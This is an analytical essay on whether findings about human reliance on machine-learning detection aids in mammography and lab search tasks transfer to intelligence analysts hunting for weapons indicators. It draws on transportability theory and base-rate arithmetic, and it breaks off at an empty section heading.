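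Both screening and intelligence analysis involve search and inference. Radiologists compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and imagery analysts spend hours scanning pictures for changes. Having plenty of time also protects less than one might expect, since the participants in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment had no time limit and still missed 30% of the rare tools. The argument from inference is therefore strong for the later stages of an analyst's work but weak for the hours she spends going through a queue of images. Rejecting the screening findings there too requires evidence that the effects of an aid change even when the task is search.

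### Cooling towers in place of letters

Some of that evidence comes from the same Sandia team that argued for common cognitive processes. Besides the letters, the team showed people photographs of real structures and asked whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, curved kind with a narrow waist found beside many power stations. The photographs without one showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam whose source was out of view. Participants worked either unaided or with a simulated aid that drew boxes and was right 80% of the time.

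In *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, a talk at a Sandia workshop, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) compared the two tasks. With letters, the aid raised accuracy both on pictures that contained a target and on pictures that did not. With cooling towers, accuracy on the pictures without a target fell when people had the aid. Divis, Howell and colleagues also report, in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, that the effects of having an aid and of the kind of output it gave, such as a false alarm, differed between the tasks. They conclude that developers need to test an aid in its specific context of use, especially when the targets are "vague or ill-defined". Many weapons indicators fit that description better than a cooling tower does.

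The most likely reason for the difference is how people check a box. Anyone can see whether a letter is a T, but a person who is unsure what makes a tower a cooling tower cannot tell by looking inside the box, so she may accept the software's answer. Gastelum and colleagues give this explanation for the false alarms that their online workers accepted. It weakens one reason behind the team's advice to prefer false alarms to misses, which is that people easily reject wrong boxes. Very few people could reject on sight a box labelled "possible reprocessing plant" around a large windowless building.

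Gastelum and colleagues keep the advice even for novices. They expect that a real user who is unsure about a false alarm would ask a peer or a specialist, who would dismiss it and teach her something, whereas she would have no reason to ask about a target that the software left unmarked. This is a sensible prediction about how offices work, but the experiment did not test it because participants had no colleagues to ask.

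The team suspected that expertise explained the gap between the two tasks, so they also showed the cooling tower pictures to a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts at their own laboratory. The online workers, whom they call novices, gained the most when the aid was right, but they classified pictures less accurately with a wrong aid than with none. The experts did no worse with a wrong aid than with none, and they still gained when the aid was right, even on pictures where the right answer was to draw no box.

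This is the best direct evidence that a finding about ordinary people may not apply to specialists, but it is weak. Gastelum and colleagues describe the comparison as a small case study, and with so few experts it could easily have missed a moderate harm. A cooling tower is also one of the easiest objects for a nuclear engineer to recognize. The aid was wrong on one picture in five, often enough to keep an expert alert. A specialist who had worked for a year with an aid that was wrong on one picture in 100 might be less careful.

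The result also gives some support to the opposing view. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues conclude in the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, that the cooling towers had similar implications to the letters when experts looked at the towers. Novices did much worse on the towers and relied more on the aid for the hardest pictures. Matzen (2022), in *When Does Seeing Become Believing*, draws the same parallel, saying that wrong output did not hurt the experts, "just like" in the letter task. That description is too favourable to the letter task, where people with an aid often found fewer of the unmarked targets than people without one. Still, much of the difference between the tasks apparently came from asking people to judge objects that they did not know well. If so, the letter findings may hold for anyone who knows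 her target, and an analyst's knowledge of her target would matter more than whether it is a weapon or a tumour.

Recognizing every cooling tower is only the first step, even for an expert. Coal-fired power stations use the same towers, and a centrifuge plant does not need one. An aid could find all the cooling towers in a country without error, and its user could confirm every box, but the user still would not know whether the country was making material for a bomb.

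### Cadets and civilians

Sandia's experts knew about nuclear plants, but their job was not to watch other countries. Two survey experiments used a military task, and the second recruited future army officers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the person then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The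 advice was correct or incorrect at random.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answer. They also built an index of each person's background in AI, based on quiz questions, experience with software and how much the person had heard about AI. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often, after more than 25% of the algorithm's suggestions, compared with 18% for people who got every round right.

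These differences are modest, and the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that could reach 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching is also an imperfect sign of automation bias, because people who correct a mistake after good advice have used the aid well. For serving analysts, the study shows at most that reliance on an algorithm varies with what people know, so a single figure for "human" automation bias would be misleading. It does not show where analysts would fall on the curve, because its participants were members of the public who were new to the task.

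Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason why people who identify aircraft in a real security setting would do it differently. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that future officers did differ. In May 2025 they gave the same experiment to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, all taking a compulsory course in international relations. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

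Kahn and colleagues defined automation bias as changing one's answer to match wrong advice from the algorithm, and counted it only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The totals appear to include rounds in which the algorithm was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). By either measure, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

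Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser, human or algorithm, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the instructions described it as still in testing. Civilians' rates were almost identical, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from trusting an algorithm too much does not stop them from trusting it too little. This would matter a great deal if it held up, but the counts suggest another explanation. About half of the advice was correct, so if the totals cover every easier round with an algorithm, 45% of rounds would be nearly all the rounds with correct advice. Most of these "rejections" would then be rounds in which the person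 had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference in automation bias is more solid, though its cause is unclear. The cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the civilians in 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes this less likely to explain the whole difference, but the groups differed in other ways too. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI caused the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

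A larger problem with applying the result to analysts is that the experiment tested only one kind of error. Participants could wrongly accept advice, but they could not overlook something because the algorithm had not flagged it. At Sandia, people were much worse at finding targets that the aid had left unmarked than at rejecting wrong boxes. The West Point study therefore shows that trained people resist the error that is easier to resist. Its participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgment of their own to defend, unlike an analyst who opens a list that software has already sorted.

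Although the setting was military, the task was more like screening bags at an airport than assessing intelligence. The cadets matched three features of an aircraft against a guide in a few seconds. They may become officers who use such software, but most will not become weapons analysts, and their answers did not affect their careers or their country.

Surveys of individuals also leave out the effects of an organization's procedures. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system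 had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So people with military training have trusted automation both too much and too little, and procedures at the Patriot batteries encouraged the first error. An intelligence service may miss more indicators because it lets analysts work only from the flagged list than because individual analysts tend to trust software.

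### The aid that worked in studies and disappointed in clinics

The history of mammography is another reason for doubt. American breast clinics began using computer-aided detection in the late 1990s. Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret selected mammograms with and without the software's marks, had suggested that it would help them find cancers they would otherwise overlook. Many clinics bought it, including the Boston hospital where Evans and colleagues later hid their 100 test cases.

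A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared American clinics that had adopted the software with clinics that had not. Radiologists who used it called back more healthy women and sent more of them for biopsies, but did not clearly find more cancers. A 2015 study by Constance Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of digital mammograms read with or without the software, and also found no improvement in accuracy. Neither study was a randomized trial, so differences between the clinics or their patients may explain some of the results. But the second study found no benefit even with newer images and after radiologists had had years to get used to the software.

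A likely reason is the mix of cases. In a reader study a large share of the mammograms show cancer, so a mark is often worth checking. In ordinary screening perhaps five women in 1,000 have cancer. If the software puts one wrong mark on each woman's images, the radiologist sees about 200 wrong marks for each woman with cancer. She may learn to ignore the marks or, if she takes them seriously, call back more healthy women.

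The finding from mammography reader studies did not carry over to ordinary screening, even though both involved radiologists looking for the same disease in the same kind of image. Generalizing from online workers who look for letters to analysts who look for centrifuge plants is a much larger step. Aids can still be useful in practice, since newer software did help in the MASAI trial. But doctors could establish that only by testing it in ordinary screening, and the encouraging reader studies of the 1990s could not have shown which generation of software would help in practice.

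### What expertise protects against

Those who think the screening findings do apply can reply that the studies tested experts too. Newly trained airport screeners and the Boston radiologists both missed more targets when targets were rare, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different errors. Knowing the target well helps a person judge whether a marked object really is one, as it did for Sandia's nuclear experts and apparently for the cadets. It seems to help much less with keeping up a careful search when almost no image contains a target. Neither the cooling-tower experiment nor the West Point study varied how often targets appeared, so neither is evidence that weapons analysts escape the prevalence effect. An experienced imagery analyst may be good at dismissing the software's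 false alarms and still miss the rare building that it failed to mark.

An analyst's expertise also covers only part of the job. An engineer who has spent 20 years on reactors has little advantage over anyone else when software flags a fermenter. Gastelum and colleagues assume that safeguards analysts and inspectors are experts in their field, even when new to the post, but expect them to decide more like novices when they occasionally meet unfamiliar technology or equipment. This is a prediction, since they did not test experts on unfamiliar objects. They recommend different models for different kinds of users, and higher accuracy where practitioners have little experience. The prediction is worrying because a state that takes an unusual route to a weapon presents analysts with the equipment they know least.

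This reply is convincing for images, but it does not answer the argument from inference. None of these experiments asked an expert to combine reports over months, with or without an aid. The nearest medical evidence is the single trial in which GPT-4 did not help physicians diagnose written cases. Someone who believes that analysis is too different from screening for the warnings about missed targets and unmarked boxes to apply must also give up the gain in sensitivity from MASAI. A service that holds this view cannot cite the success of screening as a reason to expect an aid to help its analysts.

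## The view that a finding applies only where its conditions hold

Each screening finding can be judged separately by asking what produced it and whether the same causes are at work among weapons analysts. The stricter criterion that people adopt when targets are rare might carry over while MASAI's gain in sensitivity does not, or the reverse. Computer scientists and philosophers developed this approach for medical trials and social programmes, and scholars of intelligence have a looser version.

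### Reweighting an effect for a new group

Researchers usually discuss whether a result will hold elsewhere by listing threats, meaning differences that might keep it from holding. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask instead what someone would have to assume for the result to carry over. They remark that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions. Listing the differences between a mammogram and a satellite image identifies threats without establishing which of them matter.

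In their simplest example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately in each age group. Doctors in New York want to know what the treatment would do there, but New Yorkers are older on average. The doctors can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results. In symbols,

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

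Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The prime marks New York. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in age group z when experimenters assign the treatment, rather than people choosing it for themselves. P′(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. Applying the formula to New York requires knowing the ages of its residents, but not running a trial there.

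The same calculation works for analysts. Suppose a study measures how often people classify an image correctly, first without an aid and then with one that has flagged the wrong thing. The figures below are invented, but their pattern resembles Sandia's cooling tower results, where a wrong aid hurt novices' performance but not experts'.

| Invented example | Correct without an aid | Correct with a wrong flag | Loss in points |
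|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Experts | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| The study (half novices, half experts) | 82.5% | 75% | 7.5 |
| A team that is 90% expert | 88.5% | 87% | 1.5 |

The study's headline result is a loss of 7.5 points. The loss for the team is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.5 points. A manager who copied the study's figure would expect a loss five times too large, and one who dismissed the study because half its participants were novices would have no estimate.

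The calculation assumes that the effect within each subgroup is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a selection diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects and a square points to every variable that might arise differently in the two places. In the example of the two cities, a square points to age because New York's population is older. No square points to the outcome, which amounts to assuming that the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities. If there is no reason to think that the two cities share any mechanism, every variable needs a square, and the Los Angeles trial is useless for New York. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same two researchers, gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether two places share enough for a finding to transfer.

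Much of the dispute about weapons analysts is about where to draw the squares that mark differences between settings. People who think that human search is the same everywhere would draw very few, and people who think the work is too different would draw one at almost every variable. Existing studies can settle some of these placements. Caruso and colleagues found similar prevalence effects across people and pictures, which is evidence against a square where rarity affects the searcher's criterion, although their data could have missed a small difference. The harm from a wrong flag varied with expertise at Sandia, so that finding needs reweighting by expertise before anyone applies it to a particular team.

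The choice of subgroups also matters. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded people's skill in the local language instead of their age, and that this skill tends to increase with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. They then find that New Yorkers speak the language better. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but not if New Yorkers speak better because they are older. The language data look the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell which case they are in without knowing why the cities differ.

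A job title could mislead in the same way. The ability to recognize a cooling tower probably protected Sandia's experts from wrong flags. If a third of the people titled "expert" in the invented team are missile specialists who have never studied a nuclear plant, and they respond to wrong flags as novices do, then 40% of the team are novices for this purpose, and the loss is 6 points instead of 1.5.

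### When the sum cannot be done

An outsider usually can't find out how many of an intelligence service's analysts are experts, so she can say only that the loss in the invented example lies between 0 and 15 points. If she learns that at least half of the analysts are experts, she can lower the upper limit to 7.5. The service could estimate the loss much more precisely by testing its analysts on images whose content it knows, so not knowing the mix of analysts is mostly a problem for outsiders.

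An unknown mix of easy and hard images is harder to deal with. Sandia's novices relied more on the aid for the hardest images, so the harm from a wrong flag depends on how many hard images there are. A hospital can sample its archive and count the women with dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see. An intelligence service can't count the world's well-hidden weapons sites this way, because its archive doesn't include the sites it has never found.

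Some mixes also change when the aid is introduced. New software doesn't change an analyst's age, but it may change how long she spends on each image. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss this case using a biological marker that a drug alters in the course of affecting a disease. The right weights are then the shares under the treatment, not those from before it. A service would have the wrong weights if it used how long its analysts look at images today to predict how they will do with an aid.

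The sum fails in a more basic way when a cause exists only in the new setting. Suppose one in five images the 90% expert team receives shows a site that a state has altered to fool the software. The study contained no such images. The team's loss from a wrong flag is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × e, or 1.2 + 0.2e, where e is the loss on altered sites. That is 1.2 points if e is 0 and 7.2 points if e is 30. Repeating the original study with ten times as many people would make the 1.5 more precise but would give no information about e. Estimating e would require an experiment with altered sites or a well-supported theory of how people respond to them.

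A cause that is present only in the study is less of a problem if researchers have varied it, as they have varied feedback in experiments on rare targets. The smaller shift in criterion that Caruso and colleagues found without feedback is the better guide for analysts.

### What else has to be in place

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012), a lecture by a philosopher of science, discusses the same problem using a nutrition project that failed when it was copied elsewhere. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project gave mothers in rural southern India advice on feeding their children, along with extra food and health care. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh copied the project. Six years later, according to the charity Save the Children, malnutrition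 was as common in areas with the project as in those without it, even though carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

One reason was that families often gave the child the project's food in place of its usual meals and passed those meals to someone else. Another was that the project taught mothers, who often did not make the decisions about food. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Cartwright thinks the two populations probably shared the principle that children do better when the person who controls their food understands nutrition and gives them more to eat. That person was the mother in Tamil Nadu but often was not in Bangladesh.

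Cartwright writes the general case as an equation. In simplified form,

Y = a + bX + W

where Y is the outcome for one person, X is the policy, a is that person's starting level and W stands for all the other causes. The number b is how much the policy contributes for that person, and it depends on what she calls support factors, the things that must be in place before the policy can work at all. A randomized trial gives the average of b over the people in the trial. The average will be the same elsewhere only if every combination of support factors is equally common there, or by coincidence. She also requires that the two places share the underlying principle, that the people and things in the new place play the roles the principle needs, and that every link in the chain from policy to outcome holds.

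MASAI can be divided into steps in this way. The software marked a mammogram, a radiologist who agreed recalled the woman, further tests settled whether she had cancer, and treatment could begin. Each step had support, because the marks pointed to possible tumours, radiologists knew what a tumour looks like, and hospitals had appointments for the women they recalled. In weapons work the first steps may hold equally well, since an analyst can look at a marked building and agree that it is new. But the mark points to an indicator, not a weapon, and the next step may require inspectors to enter a country that does not let them in.

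*Does this policy work here?*, a guide by Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), advises planners to go through such a chain step by step. Besides the support factors, they should write down what could stop or weaken each step and what would guard against it. The guide's example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados, where manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and so did not need to raise prices as much. The guide also advises planners to identify the activity that should bring about each step, because the same step can happen in different ways that need different support. A higher price can put off buyers who mind the cost, or it can remind buyers of health warnings, which works only if they have heard the warnings and care about them.

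An aid can likewise help in more than one way. It can point out something the analyst would have overlooked, which helps only if she can judge the mark when she sees it. It can also remove harmless images to free her time, which helps only if those images really are harmless and she spends the time on the others. MASAI's software did some of both, since it marked suspicious areas and decided which mammograms got two readers. A service that wanted its aid to remove images would need to know how often it discards one that matters. MASAI provides no figure for that, because a radiologist read even the lowest-scored mammograms.

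Cartwright's argument can also support the view that search works the same way everywhere. Galileo studied gravity with balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs. Experiments in which people search for a letter T on a cloudy background might likewise reveal something general about attention. But Cartwright argues that the slope experiment cannot itself show that there is a constant to measure, so theory and other evidence have to show it. Similar results across kinds of picture provide some of this evidence for the prevalence effect. There is much less evidence that the benefit of an aid is general, since older mammography software did well in reader studies but failed in ordinary clinics with the same disease.

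Findings of harm may therefore carry over to new settings more easily than findings of benefit. An analyst can miss an unmarked target just by searching less carefully where the software has found nothing, whereas an aid improves what her service knows only if every link in the chain holds. It is still not safe to believe only the findings of harm, since Cartwright stresses that people also go wrong by rejecting programmes that would have worked for them.

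A fair objection to this approach is that it can justify any conclusion, because no two settings are alike and a sceptic can always name another support factor that might be missing. The approach is useful only if the sceptic has to say how the missing factor would change the result. For example, a sceptic could point out that analysts hold security clearances, but nobody has suggested how that would affect whether they overlook an unmarked building. A more relevant difference is that analysts rarely learn whether they were right, which has known consequences.

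### Medicine's methods without its numbers

Some scholars of intelligence have long looked to medicine, mostly for its practices rather than its results. In 2005 Stephen Marrin and the physician Jonathan Clemente compared analysts with doctors. In *Intelligence Analysis Turning a Craft Into a Profession*, Marrin repeats their conclusion that intelligence analysis is "very similar to medical diagnosis", reasoning that both combine skills learned by practice with specialized knowledge learned by study. He also cites Clemente's remark that medical students often hear that medicine is an art and not a science, which many analysts believe about their own work. Marrin accepts that the two fields have different subjects, since analysts study events in foreign countries.

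The comparison with medical diagnosis is a reason to train analysts more the way hospitals train doctors, but not a reason to expect that an aid that raises a radiologist's sensitivity by seven points will do the same for an analyst. Diagnosis is also less like an analyst's work than screening is, because a doctor facing a sick patient already knows that something is wrong. Most patients also want the doctor to find the cause, while a government with a secret program doesn't want it found.

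The most detailed case for borrowing methods is the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), written by a committee of researchers at the request of the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The committee asked what scientific evidence exists on each method analysts use and how well the method works under the agencies' own conditions. It advised the agencies to stop relying on methods just because they seem sensible, and to test current and proposed methods in conditions as close as possible to normal work.

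The committee drew its reasons from medicine, where doctors had used some procedures for years before anyone tested them properly. One was right-heart catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart to measure pressure. A 1996 study linked it to more deaths. Later randomized trials found neither harm nor benefit, but a routine procedure that does not help is still a good argument for testing. Intelligence agencies had likewise taught structured analytic techniques widely without systematically evaluating them. One such technique is to list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The committee saw theoretical reasons to expect these techniques both to improve analysis and to interfere with it, so only testing could show which they do.

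The committee also recommended that analysts state probabilities as numbers, such as a 75% chance that a country has a stockpile of biological weapons or a 90% chance that a leader will be in power at the end of the year. An agency can then check whether about three quarters of the claims an analyst rates at 75% turn out to be true. Meteorologists and professional horse-race handicappers are good at assigning accurate probabilities, and both get plenty of prompt feedback. The agency will know at the end of the year whether the leader is still in power, but the truth about the stockpile may stay hidden for decades.

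The National Research Council listed barriers to learning that intelligence agencies face and doctors mostly do not. Secrecy can keep an agency from examining its own performance. A prediction can lead a government to act and prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look wrong. The public also judges agencies without knowing the details of their work. The committee thought that these barriers made evaluation harder but still worth doing.

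Analysts have resisted numerical probabilities because they think the numbers imply more precision than their evidence supports. In response, the National Research Council cited a Canadian defence researcher who reported that simple training had markedly improved analysts' judgments with little disruption. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it came from a presentation to the committee. Other critics doubt that accuracy is the right measure, since policymakers may value a report that helps them think even if its forecast is wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares accuracy with two other measures, whether a report met professional standards and whether it made a difference to a decision maker, and judges none of the three perfect.

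These objections are stronger against judgments about states than against flags, because a government may act on any one judgment but rarely acts on a single flag. An agency could also test its analysts on images of known sites without settling what intelligence is for.

The committee wrote before machine learning had become common in this work. Eight years later, the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) took a similar position on analysts who work alongside AI systems: existing research on human behaviour would be relevant, but the new arrangement would raise problems that need their own research. One of its examples is a system that selects information for an analyst, asks her to rate it and adjusts its later selections to her ratings. In MASAI, a radiologist's opinion of one mammogram did not affect which marks she saw on the next. An analyst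 whose aid learns from her might gradually see only what she already thinks is important, and reweighting screening results cannot estimate that effect.

### The conditions in doubt

MASAI's result rested on four conditions that screening programmes can largely take for granted and weapons analysts cannot.

Screening programs know roughly how many women in 1,000 have breast cancer, so they can estimate how many false alarms to expect for each cancer they find. Nobody has the equivalent figure for secret weapons programs. An analyst could be just as good as a radiologist at telling targets from harmless items and still not know what share of her flags are correct.

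Biopsies and follow-up gave the investigators an independent check on their readers. Without such a check, an intelligence service cannot calculate the sensitivity of its analysts or its aid, and the analysts do not get feedback they might learn from.

Unlike a tumour, a state can respond to a detection aid by hiding its buildings, moving its equipment or building something harmless that looks suspicious. The aid's sensitivity could therefore fall after a service starts to use it, even if the service measured sensitivity correctly beforehand.

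Swedish clinics already had two readers examine each mammogram, and the MASAI trial used software to decide which ones needed the second reader. If an intelligence service does not already use two readers, the trial's comparison with double reading does not describe the change the service would be making.

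## Unknown base rates and the value of a flag

Applying MASAI's accuracy to rarer and rarer targets gives an idea of how much the missing base rate matters.

### One aid at three prevalences

Suppose an intelligence service had an aid and analysts who together did as well as the AI group in the MASAI trial, flagging 80.5% of targets and correctly passing 98.5% of harmless items. They go through 100,000 satellite images, 800 of which show a target, about the same prevalence as in MASAI. They flag 80.5% of the 800, or 644. They also flag 1.5% of the 99,200 harmless images, or 1,488. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that really contain a target, so here it is 644 out of 2,132, or about 30%. For any prevalence p,

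PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table repeats the sum with fewer targets and everything else unchanged.

| Targets among 100,000 images | Targets flagged | Harmless images flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 644 | 1,488 | 2,132 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,499 | 1,579 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,500 | 1,508 | 0.5% |

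The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost every image is harmless in all three cases, but the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the number of targets. About one flag in 20 is correct with 100 targets, and about one in 190 with 10 targets.

An analyst can't reliably tell which case she is in by counting the flags, because 100 targets produce only 71 more flags than 10 do, and a tiny error in the specificity can hide that difference. Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 98.4% to 98.6% for MASAI's specificity, which they measured on about 53,000 women in each group. If the aid produces 1,550 flags, there are about 63 targets at a specificity of 98.5% and about 190 at 98.6%. At 98.4%, harmless images alone would produce about 1,600 flags, so there may be no targets. An intelligence service would probably know its aid's specificity far less precisely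 than the Swedish researchers knew theirs.

Even with 10 targets, a flag is strong evidence. It is about 54 times as likely when a target is present as when one is absent (80.5% versus 1.5%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of a target before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 10 targets among 100,000 images, a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:186. The service could measure the ratio by testing its aid on images whose content it knows, but such a test would not reveal the odds before the flag.

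A common remedy is to add a second check. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) illustrates this for American defence officials with an invented cargo screener. The screener raises an alarm on 90 of 100 items that contain explosives and on 500 of 10,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of its alarms are right. A more elaborate machine then examines the 590 suspicious items and confirms 88 of the 90 real threats, along with 25 harmless items. As a result, 78% of the final alarms are right, but the second check misses two threats that the first had caught.

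Applying Cazares's second machine to the flags in the table would raise the share that are right from 30% to 89% with 800 targets, from 5% to 51% with 100, and from 0.5% to about 10% with 10. Without knowing the number of targets, the analyst would still not know whether a twice-flagged image had about a one-in-two or a one-in-ten chance of showing a target. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a fertiliser plant that resembles a weapons plant in one image may also resemble one in the next.

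### How much evidence to require

The base rate also affects how much evidence an analyst should demand before she flags an item herself. If she flags a harmless item, somebody wastes time on it. If she passes over a target, the service loses whatever the target would have revealed. She should flag the item when the probability that it contains a target, multiplied by the cost of a miss, is at least as large as the probability that it is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The odds of a target after she has seen the evidence are the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p), so the rule becomes

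likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 of 100,000 items are targets, the odds against any one item being a target are 999 to 1, and the analyst should flag items with a likelihood ratio of about 1 or more. If only 10 are targets, the odds are 9,999 to 1, and she should require a ratio of about 10. If her estimate of the base rate is off by a factor of ten, her threshold will be too.

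The harm from the wrong threshold depends on how well she can tell targets from harmless items. MASAI's figures correspond to a d′ of about 3.0. If the evidence follows the normal distributions that d′ assumes, a threshold of 1 catches 93.5% of targets and flags 6.5% of harmless items, while a threshold of 10 catches 77.5% of targets and flags 1.1% of harmless items. The table gives the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

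| Real targets | Targets the analyst assumes | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,145 | 2.3 | about 3,400 |
| 10 | 100 | 6,490 | 0.6 | about 7,100 |
| 100 | 100 | 6,480 | 6.5 | about 13,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,140 | 22.5 | about 23,700 |

Misestimating the base rate by a factor of ten in either direction roughly doubles the cost. That is serious but much less than a tenfold increase, because an aid this good scores most items well above or well below both thresholds. A weaker aid would leave more items between the two.

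People do not do this calculation in their heads. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work, relying on her own estimates of the relevant quantities, though not necessarily consciously. According to *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, she will set her criterion in the wrong place if she misjudges the base rate, the costs, or how much targets resemble harmless items.

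Software has the same weakness if a service copies its settings from elsewhere. Under the normal-curve assumption, MASAI's readers and software behaved as if a missed cancer were about 17 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. A service that kept that criterion for a queue with 10 targets in 100,000 would be treating a miss as about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without anyone having chosen that figure.

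### Sandia's advice on false alarms

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to let an aid raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer targets. Under the rule, this advice is right if a miss is bad enough to outweigh the rarity of targets. At the 60% prevalence in their letter experiments, (1 − p)/p is only 0.67, so a searcher who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should flag anything even slightly suspicious.

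Suppose developers loosen a MASAI-like aid until it catches 90% of targets instead of 80.5%. On the same normal curves, its false alarms rise from 1.5% to about 4% of harmless items. The number of extra false alarms for each extra target found is then

- about 6 in a set of 500 images with 20 targets, such as analysts might order after a tip;
- about 33 with 800 targets in 100,000 images;
- about 265 with 100 targets;
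- about 2,660 with 10 targets.

The advice is therefore sensible for a small set of images that analysts already have reason to suspect, but doubtful for a search of every image. With 10 targets, the service gets about 2,500 more false alarms and finds about one more target. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to dismiss, dismissing the extra ones takes about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of one person's work.

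Twenty-one weeks would be well worth spending if the extra target were the only sign of a hidden enrichment plant. But a program usually leaves several signs, so the aid can miss one without missing the program. If a program produced six signs and the aid had an independent 80.5% chance of flagging each one, it would miss all six only about once in 18,000 times. The true risk is much higher because real signs are not independent, and a state that hides one building well probably hides the others well too. Still, a service that treats every missed image as a missed weapons program will set its aid to flag far too many images.

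Gastelum and colleagues expect more senior staff to dismiss the extra false alarms. That works when there are only a few, but with more, the senior staff will have a queue too. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues modelled guards responding to alarms at protected sites and found that even low rates of false alarms can slow the response because alarms wait behind one another. The threshold rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but once there is a queue, each new one also delays the genuine alarms behind it.

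Gastelum and colleagues also advise developers to aim for reasonable performance and not to chase small improvements. Whether this is good advice also depends on prevalence, because a small gain in specificity is one of the most valuable improvements a developer can make when targets are rare. If 60% of images contained targets, raising specificity from 98.5% to 99.5% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 98.8% to 99.6%. With 10 targets in 100,000 images, it would remove 1,000 of the 1,500 false alarms and triple that share, from 0.5% to 1.6%.

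### Counts of weapons programs

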